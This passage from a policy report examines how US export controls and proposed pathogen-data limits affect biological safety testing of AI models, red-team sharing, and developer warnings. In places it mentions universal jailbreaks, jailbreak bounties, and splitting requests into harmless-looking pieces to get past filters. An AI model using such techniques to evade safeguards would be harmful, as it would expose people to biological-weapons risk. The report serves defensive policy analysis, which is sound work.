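The first was export control, where Lehane wanted BIS and DDTC to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports involved in AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and in "other sensitive domains". Alternatively, they could confirm that companies don't need authorisation. He wrote that either step would let companies work with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process.

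His second example was the law on child sexual abuse material. He asked the Justice Department to give responsible companies immunity when they test whether their models produce such material. The companies would have to work under strict containment and follow protocols approved by the department's child exploitation section or a similarly reputable body.

Lehane didn't describe a biological test that licensing had delayed, or say how many experts OpenAI had left out. His request that the agencies confirm no authorisation was needed suggested that OpenAI was unsure whether the rules applied to its work, which is a different problem from waiting too long for a licence. He also didn't explain who would vet the personnel, or what would stop a company from labelling ordinary product development as safety work.

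OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because an export authorisation would save it time and legal fees whether or not its tests improved. Most of the 11-page letter concerns electricity, tax credits, building permits and government purchasing. Lehane also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier-model safety for companies that cooperate with CAISI.

Still, export licensing for biological tests is an obscure complaint, so OpenAI's lawyers had probably run into the question in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the letter as a sign that the obstacles are "genuine operational challenges". The letter is reasonable evidence that a leading developer worries about these obstacles, but weak evidence that they made any test worse.

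### Who has done the testing

Export rules do not seem to regularly keep foreigners out of biological testing, since developers' system cards show that British organisations have done some of the most sensitive work. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic credited Faculty, a London company, with helping to develop tests of multistep pathogen analysis. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found seven *universal jailbreaks* (methods that defeat the safeguards on nearly any harmful question) for its ChatGPT agent.

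That September, OpenAI added that it had let UK AISI use helpful-only models and prototype safeguards, and had shown it internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. These are among the most sensitive things a developer has. OpenAI didn't say which licence or exception, if any, it had relied on. The *Science* paper that Bloomfield and colleagues cite is similar evidence. It shows that foreign experts matter, but also that an international team finished its work under the existing rules.

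System cards usually name the outside organisations that ran tests, but not the nationalities of the people who graded the answers. No card from OpenAI or Anthropic seems to describe a biological team restricted to US persons, or to attribute a missing result to export review. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of these tests excluded foreign experts.

Real harm might also stay hidden. A company gains nothing by announcing that it tested a model without the best experts, and if it shared controlled material without a licence, disclosing that would mean admitting a violation. Federal law also generally keeps licence applications confidential. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against the claim that the rules have crippled testing, but it can't rule out smaller losses.

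The evidence that secrecy law limits testing is clearer, but it concerns nuclear weapons. In its February 2025 system card for deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, OpenAI said that it had no access to classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic reported in its Claude Opus 4 system card that it relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for nuclear risks, and that the agency gives it only high-level measurements and guidance. Developers haven't reported a similar gap for biology, but they might not know of one because they can't see what the government knows about old weapons programmes.

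### Losing access to the model

The best-documented interruption of foreign testing came from the June 2026 order, which restricted the models themselves. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by Mint. Anthropic's foreign biologists lost access along with everybody else and regained it about two weeks later. Nobody has reported that a biological test stopped as a result, though a test that depended on those biologists probably could not have continued.

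Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from its allies. Their subject is cyber defence, but a foreign testing institute has the same problem. An order withdrawing access can arrive without warning, so the institute can't plan for it as it can for a 38-day licence.

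In September, UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had given the model to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ITPro. Later that month, ITPro relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic either. In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A powerful model therefore missed at least one independent check, and nobody knows whether that check would have found a biological weakness.

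Some cooperation continued. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published the assessment a week after the model's release. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes access to frontier models as fragmented, with developers making different arrangements for different users. A foreign tester may therefore find it harder to get access to the model than to get permission to read the test's answer key.

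### A public test that export law helped to shape

The clearest example of export law affecting a test's content is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024 in a project led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, including 1,273 on biology. Before its release, experts removed questions they considered too sensitive, and the team checked that the rest complied with the EAR and the ITAR.

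Most of the proxy test's questions ask about knowledge that is close to something dangerous, such as an earlier step or a related method, on the assumption that a model that knows one probably knows the other. Anybody can therefore download the test, including a Brazilian student who would need a licence to see some developers' private questions. But a high score doesn't show that a model can help with the dangerous part. The biology questions have also become too easy. By August 2025, xAI was reporting that Grok 4 answered more than 80% of them correctly.

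Export law is not to blame for all of this, because a responsible team would have removed the most dangerous questions anyway to avoid helping attackers. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 200 prompts of their own about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They told the affected developers about the results before publishing, and withheld the full set of prompts and the code that disguised them. They said they withheld this material to prevent misuse, and did not mention export rules.

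Since WMDP, the most demanding biological tests have mostly stayed private. SecureBio gives its virology questions to developers without publishing them, and Scale AI does not publish its DualChem questions. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code from the *Science* paper. It checks who is asking for them and why, and gives different users different levels of access. Export law still applies, since sending American files to Geneva is an export, but most files of this kind wouldn't need a licence because Switzerland belongs to the Australia Group.

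### Tests also fall short for other reasons

Any harm from export rules has to be compared with testers' other problems. In June 2025 more than 50 experts met in Washington to discuss AI and biological risk, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises their views. They thought testing was falling behind because models improve so quickly and biology is hard to measure. Results vary between laboratories, and much of the skill involved is unwritten practical knowledge. One participant pointed out that research guiding policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

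Academic studies can take years and still be useful, but a developer has to finish testing before it releases the model. A month's wait for a licence can therefore matter more than a comparison with a three-year lag suggests.

Safeguards can also interfere with tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky biology questions. Outside testers who can use only the public version may therefore underestimate the model's capabilities. A developer can withhold a helpful-only version from them for commercial or security reasons, even if the law allows sharing it.

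### Repairing the safeguards

When a red-teamer gets past a filter, an engineer needs her prompt to reproduce the failure, the model's answer to see what got through, and usually an explanation of which part was dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can use this material to train the model on examples of questions it should refuse and on prompts that have gotten past its refusals before. They can also train a separate classifier, sometimes from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

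Export law affects some of this material much more than the rest. The model's full answer, together with the expert's explanation of the step that makes it work, is the most likely to need a licence. An example of a refusal is usually just a dangerous question and a refusal to answer, so it contains no know-how for producing anything. A trick such as dividing a request into harmless-looking pieces isn't biological know-how.

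A developer can therefore often give a foreign engineer the prompt but withhold the answer. However, an engineer who doesn't know which part of the answer was dangerous may have to block the whole subject. If legal limits are weakening safeguards, the result may be cruder filters, which vaccine researchers would probably notice first. This is an inference, since no developer has published a comparison of filters built with and without the full details.

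Detailed reports have reached engineers in at least some cases. OpenAI said UK AISI's findings had led it to fix its software, change how it enforces its policies and train classifiers against particular attacks. This work took frequent contact between the two teams, which would have been difficult if each message had needed a licence.

### Warning a rival company

A method that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's, so developers have a reason to warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Little is publicly known about what they have shared under it.

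Export rules apply to these warnings as they do to any other message. Google belongs to the Forum, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London. A warning from OpenAI to Google DeepMind could therefore be an export to Britain, even though OpenAI and Google are both American companies.

Competition law is a separate concern. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that tell each other about prices or release plans can break it. A prompt that defeats a filter reveals little such information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law, and much the same reasoning should apply to exchanges about biological threats. But the two agencies don't seem to have said that it does, and in December 2024 they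 withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Lawyers can reduce the risk by limiting what engineers put in a warning. The prompt and a description of the failure are usually enough for another company to test its own model, so the sender can leave out launch dates and customer names. An agreement that no company will release a model until all have fixed the problem would be much riskier, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

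### What the limits achieve

A file of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, with expert notes on the best answers, would be valuable to an attacker. Sharing it with more people increases the risk that someone will copy it or lose a laptop containing it. Leaks also ruin tests, because published questions can end up in the next model's training data. Export rules make companies record who has such files and think before forwarding them, which less careful companies might not otherwise do.

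The rules are a clumsy way to prevent leaks because they restrict access by nationality. Restricting access to people who need a file would protect it better.

The Frontier Model Forum lists export controls on dangerous biological goods and technology as a safeguard, alongside screening DNA orders and vetting laboratory staff. Export controls make it harder for someone to turn a chatbot's advice into a weapon, so the companies that want them loosened to make testing easier also benefit from them.

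Critics of the licensing rules may still support some limits on information. Doni Bloomfield co-wrote both the argument that export controls may increase biological risk and a proposal to restrict some scientific data. The proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data about pathogens into five levels, with stricter limits for data that could give an AI model more dangerous abilities. The two positions are consistent because a developer can keep a dataset from the public and still show it to a screened foreign tester.

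Export law may also encourage testing. If a developer is legally responsible when its model gives controlled information to a foreign user, it has a reason to find out beforehand whether the model will do so. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point themselves and want the agencies to strengthen the incentive and make the tests easier to run.

For now the incentive is probably weak, because neither agency has confirmed that developers are responsible for such answers. The risk of prosecution could even discourage a cynical company from testing, because criminal liability requires wilfulness, and a test report showing that the model gives out controlled information would help a prosecutor prove it.

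The legal incentive to test also doesn't quite match the risks. Just Security describes the export rules as designed for transfers of fixed information between known parties, and the control lists mostly name agents that governments already worry about. A developer that tested only to avoid liability would check whether its model explains how to produce a listed cattle virus, but would have less reason to check whether the model can design a new, unlisted pathogen.

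## How could the rules be changed?

As of December 2026, BIS, DDTC and Congress do not appear to have changed the rules for testing AI models on biology. The two agencies could remove much of the uncertainty with a few pages of written guidance. They could go further and let approved organisations share controlled information with screened foreign experts without individual licences. Some researchers also want new limits on the pathogen data that AI models learn from. A government could adopt both kinds of reform, but limits on data would increase the need for licences unless officials wrote the two sets of rules together.

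### What officials and Congress have done

In 2026, BIS's regulatory plan covered other parts of AI policy, namely the export measures in the administration's AI Action Plan and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Commerce Department could also revisit access to models. It reserved the right to "reevaluate" when it lifted its controls on Anthropic in June, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

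DDTC's published proposals concerned ordinary arms exports. In June it proposed simpler reporting of commissions and political contributions connected with foreign arms sales, as Crowell & Moring's *State Department Proposes ITAR Part 130 Amendments* (2026) describes. An August notice from the State Department (2026) dealt with aircraft survivability equipment. Either agency may have reassured a developer privately, since neither has to publish every answer to a company's question.

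Congress has considered several relevant measures, including two sections of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill. One would require the Defense Department to develop a framework for biological risks from AI models, and forbid it from buying models that don't fit the framework. The other would tighten the rules by stopping certain organisations that work with the department from giving sensitive synthetic-biology information to "foreign entities of concern". Neither would help a foreign tester get permission to read a transcript. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), a statement from a biotechnology commission that Congress set up, describes both sections.

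The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would make companies that train frontier models submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. More outsiders would then need to read confidential test material, but Saxena's summary mentions no matching relief from export licensing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it by 1 December. Any bill that hasn't passed Congress when the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

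Senators Schiff and Banks offered an amendment in July that would make it easier for developers to warn each other. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would exempt companies from competition law when they exchange information in good faith to test for or reduce certain AI risks, such as AI helping with biological weapons. Companies could also agree to delay a release if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. The amendment doesn't change export law, so a warning to a foreign laboratory could still need a licence. The Senate left the amendment pending with more than a hundred others, and it isn't clear that it came to a vote.

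### Written guidance

BIS and DDTC could issue guidance without Congress or changes to their regulations. Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to confirm that genuine biological evaluations serve US security, and to explain which kind of licence suits these evaluations. They also want BIS to state that testing a model doesn't count as supporting weapons work, which would settle most of the uncertainty about the activity ban.

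Worked examples would probably be the most useful guidance. The agencies could say whether they control an answer key compiled from public papers, whether a model's wrong answer counts as technology, and who the exporter is when a chatbot replies to a foreign user. On this last question, Just Security argues that the agencies should demand strict compliance only for the most sensitive subjects, because no filter works every time. It also recommends that they consider whether foreign models already give the same answers.

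Guidance would help an independent researcher as much as a large developer, because nobody would have to apply or qualify for it. It would require few new records, though a careful company would keep its test plan and its notes on how it classified each document. The main danger is that loose wording could let a company describe ordinary product development as an evaluation. Agencies can also withdraw guidance, and courts don't have to follow it. But prosecutors would struggle to show that a company wilfully broke the law by doing something the agency had said was legal.

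Guidance can't replace a licence that the regulations require, so the Brazilian biologist would still need one to read a controlled answer key.

### Faster licences that last longer

Both agencies can already grant licences that last several years, so this reform would mostly change how they handle applications. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for expedited review with guaranteed response times. DDTC has expedited a whole class of applications before, starting in September 2024 with every application for Australia and Britain while companies learned to use a new exemption for those countries, according to DLA Piper (2026). It now expedites only applications that meet set criteria.

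A good licence for AI testing would describe kinds of information instead of particular documents. It would name the foreign experts and let the developer add others later by notifying the agency. In return, the developer would screen the experts, log which files each one opened, and report to the agency periodically. A company could misuse a broad description to pass on ordinary product know-how, but officials would at least know who had received it and could inspect the logs.

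A guaranteed response time means little if an agency can miss it without consequence. When an agency misses the deadline, the application could go to a senior official for a decision. This would be safer than treating silence as approval, which might let an understaffed office approve transfers without anyone reading the applications. Small testing firms would gain least from faster licensing because many have no export lawyer and might never apply.

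### A general authorisation

A general authorisation is a published permission that anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. OpenAI asked the White House for one in 2025, and BIS and DDTC have both issued something similar. When BIS put new controls on quantum-computing technology in September 2024, it issued a general licence so that employers could keep sharing the technology with many of their foreign staff, in some cases on condition that they reported doing so. In 2022 DDTC began a trial of "open general licences" for passing some unclassified military items among Australia, Britain and Canada.

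OpenAI left it unclear what would count as safety work. BIS could borrow the definition of purpose in the Schiff–Banks amendment, which was written for competition law. Under that definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the information may serve any other purpose. The amendment also requires the recipient to have internal controls against other uses, and a company that claims the exemption must prove its good faith. For export purposes, BIS could add screening of each foreign expert and a log of what they read.

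This authorisation would be easier to abuse than a licence, because officials would not review an application first. Expert notes that help one team repair a filter could help another team train a better biology model, and a company that sells to drug developers has a commercial reason to want such a model. BIS could require companies to register before they first use the authorisation and to keep test notes away from staff who train commercial models.

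An authorisation of this kind can also end quickly, as Anthropic customers' access to models did in June. It wouldn't protect anyone from criminal statutes or foreign law.

### A new exception and a matching exemption

Bloomfield and colleagues go furthest by proposing an EAR licence exception and a parallel ITAR exemption for approved organisations. The agencies would write both into their regulations, so removing them would normally take another amendment. An organisation might have to limit sharing to people from specified low-risk countries, screen its staff and follow biosecurity procedures. It would also keep evaluation records for government review and undergo periodic audits.

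Limiting the EAR exception to low-risk countries would make it much less useful. Experts from allied countries can already see most EAR-controlled biology without a licence, so an exception for them would mainly help with ricin and saxitoxin. It would not help the Brazilian biologist, or a Chinese engineer who has to repair a filter. BIS could approve people individually, whatever their nationality, but that would bring back much of the work of licensing. The ITAR exemption would change more, because even British and Canadian experts currently need permission.

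DDTC could copy the structure of its exemption for Britain and Australia, though that exemption excludes biological agents. More than 700 British and Australian persons have become authorised users, according to DLA Piper. They can't use the exemption to transfer anything to countries under US arms restrictions, and US controls still apply to whatever they make from American technical data. The State Department published the exemption as an interim rule in August 2024, and later responded to public comments and finalised it with changes.

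Congress had amended the Arms Export Control Act to allow that exemption. Otherwise, the Act generally lets the President exempt a whole country from ITAR licensing only after making a binding agreement with it. This limit probably would not apply to an exemption for one narrow activity, but DDTC might want Congress to confirm that.

The closest precedent for exempting defensive work comes from computer security. In 2015 BIS proposed to control technology for "intrusion software", and security companies objected that they would need licences to discuss software flaws with their own foreign staff. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of governments that had agreed on the control, excluded technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. BIS adopted the exclusions in 2021.

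The Australia Group could write a similar exclusion for AI testing, and its members could then adopt it together. A biological exclusion would need stricter limits on who receives the information, because the human body can't be patched the way software usually can after someone reveals a flaw. Agreeing on the exclusion could also take years, as it did for software.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the same relief for chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, because developers usually test for all these risks together. BIS and DDTC couldn't provide all of it, since the Energy Department licenses much nuclear know-how under separate rules.

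### Britain's law on testing for child-abuse images

Britain has already chosen to authorise AI testers in another field. The Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalises making an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. A tester who got a model to produce such an image could commit the offence, so developers had no safe way to test their safeguards directly.

In November 2025 the government proposed using its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for these images. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. Ministers would set the conditions, and the government promised to consult experts on how testers should store the material, prevent leaks and protect their staff's wellbeing. The bill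 appears to have become law in spring 2026. Ministers still have to set out the details in regulations, and it isn't clear whether they have authorised anybody yet.

An authorised tester knows before starting that the testing is lawful, unlike someone who has to rely on the reasonable-excuse defence in section 58 of the Terrorism Act. Parliament could apply the same method to section 58 by letting ministers authorise named organisations to test models for information useful to terrorists.

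The British law is a weaker model for US export controls. The law on abuse images obstructed the test itself, while US law generally allows a developer to ask a model about biological weapons but restricts which foreigners may see the answer. Permission to create the material would therefore not solve the American problem of sharing it. A trained reviewer can also usually recognise an abusive image at a glance and delete it, whereas several experts may have to study a biological answer before they agree on how dangerous it is, and engineers need to keep it until they have repaired the safeguards.

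### Safe harbours for independent testers

Independent testers have also asked for protection from developers. The 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also promise not to close these researchers' accounts. An independent body, such as a university, would help decide who qualifies, to keep companies from giving access only to friendly critics.

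A developer can give up its own legal claims against testers, but it can't grant an export licence or prevent a prosecution. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't bring federal hacking charges over good-faith computer-security research, and it could adopt a similar policy for biological testing. Only Congress could give testers a firm legal defence, perhaps on condition that they stored the model's dangerous answers securely and reported weaknesses to the developer first.

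An attacker could also claim to be a researcher. Registration before a test would make this harder, because someone caught with dangerous answers couldn't invent a study afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI used a stricter method for its ChatGPT agent. It invited people to apply to attack the agent's biological safeguards, chose the participants, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, and offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. This is safer than opening the test to everyone, but it lets the company decide who tests its product and what they may publish.

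### Limiting the data that models learn from

The pathogen-data framework by Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict information before any model learns from it. It would apply only to newly created data and leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The framework's data levels depend on what a model could learn from the data and are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data | Main security measures |
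|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anybody | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities | As above, with hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
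| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | As above, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Users who pass screening first | As above, with facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

In a *trusted research environment*, scientists run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading a copy. They can take out only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous pathogen data, a scientist could train an AI model inside the environment but couldn't take out its raw weights.

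Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that name virus families and quantities of data, so that scientists wouldn't have to guess what someone might do with their results. Lead scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check each decision by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Officials would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak.

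The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, unlike many existing US policies on risky research. If Congress didn't act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, could start by applying them to its own grantees.

BIS could instead restrict more biological information by expanding the Commerce list, as the forum post *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* suggests. The post describes the fundamental-research exclusion as an obstacle, though perhaps not for the highest-risk material. However, export controls would protect training data poorly, because an American developer could still obtain the data from an American laboratory and train a model on it.

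### Does leaving data out make models less dangerous?

Early studies suggest that leaving sensitive data out of training does limit what a model can do, at least for specialised biological models. Bloomfield and colleagues cite work on ESM3, a model that generates proteins. It did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was then poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

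Some of the people who proposed the framework then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports the view that the data matters, but it also means anyone with an open model and the right data can restore some of the missing ability. The framework could keep future models from learning from richer new experiments, but it wouldn't withdraw the large collections of virus sequences that are already public, so models could still learn from those.

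These tests measured prediction, which is far from making a weapon. The framework also assumes that experimental data on what a virus does is especially important. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict, from sequences alone, how well viruses survive and reproduce. If models can work out the rest of what a virus does from ordinary sequences, restricting the experimental data would achieve much less.

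*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for language models. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and kept their other skills. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. They were also far smaller than the models leading developers sell, and a more capable model might fill more of the gaps by reasoning.

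### What the limits would cost researchers

Scientists use biological AI tools to develop vaccines, hardier crops and treatments suited to individual patients. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that limits on these tools should therefore be proportionate. Limits on data would affect the same work. A vaccine researcher might have to wait for approval, learn to use a secure system and have every result checked before showing it to a colleague.

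Secure environments are expensive, especially if they need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees covering some of its running costs. They also want deadlines and appeals, because NIH committees can take months to answer requests for human genetic data and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions.

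Researchers could benefit in return, because developers might have less reason to keep their biological models closed if the data needed to restore a dangerous ability were hard to get. But this depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since a laboratory elsewhere could otherwise publish the same kind of data.

### Free-speech objections

US courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, meaning a government order or licensing system that stops people from publishing. A rule that prevented a privately funded scientist from publishing her own unclassified data would be open to challenge as a prior restraint. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that the ITAR was unconstitutional where it required scientists to get permission before disclosing privately developed ideas about cryptography. The same year, in *United States v. Edler Industries*, a federal appeals court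 avoided a similar problem by reading the ITAR to cover only technical data directly related to particular items on the Munitions List.

The government could argue that a large dataset is a raw material for building models and doesn't express anything. That argument became harder to make in 2011, when the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a case about records of doctors' prescriptions, that creating and sharing information is speech. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine proposals to license AI models and classify AI research, and find that the Constitution places "significant constraints" on the government. They don't discuss pathogen data, but classifying AI research raises much the same question, because in both cases the government would be restricting scientists' unpublished work.

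It would help the framework in court that it is narrow, covers only new data, and provides for quick decisions and appeals, which courts generally expect when the government licenses speech. Its weakest point is that it applies to everybody. An NIH policy would be easier to defend than a law, because the government has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants. But such a policy would leave out the private laboratories that Bloomfield and colleagues think the rules should cover. The proposals to ease export licensing avoid this legal difficulty because they would remove a restriction on speech.

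### Could both reforms work together?

A government could give screened testers wider access while limiting what developers may use to train models. For example, a British virologist could enter a secure environment and use level 4 data to write test questions, while an American developer without approval couldn't download the same data for training. Access would depend on how each person planned to use the data, and nationality would matter less than it does now.

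The new limits could also create licensing problems. If the Pathogen Data Board stopped a laboratory from publishing new virus data, the data would remain subject to the EAR, and some of it could fall under entry 1E001. A Brazilian scientist who could otherwise have downloaded it freely might then need both the board's approval and a BIS licence. To avoid this, BIS could extend any new exception to people the board has already approved.

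Safeguards would need an exception too. A filter that recognises dangerous answers is often an AI model itself, and developers may train it on dangerous examples. If they could never take the filter out of the secure environment, they couldn't use it in their products. The board could allow filters out after checking that nobody could recover the restricted data from them, though that would be hard to check.

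The two reforms could share a system for vetting people. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes vetting users of biological AI tools with checks modelled on those banks use to prevent money laundering. It points out that many of these tools run as online services, so their providers can control who uses them. Under a shared system, an expert who had passed one set of checks could work for several developers without being vetted again. Universities could vouch for their own scientists, but a freelance red-teamer would need someone else to do it.

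Developers would also have to keep their testing and training teams apart. Otherwise, the next model could learn restricted data from test questions based on it.
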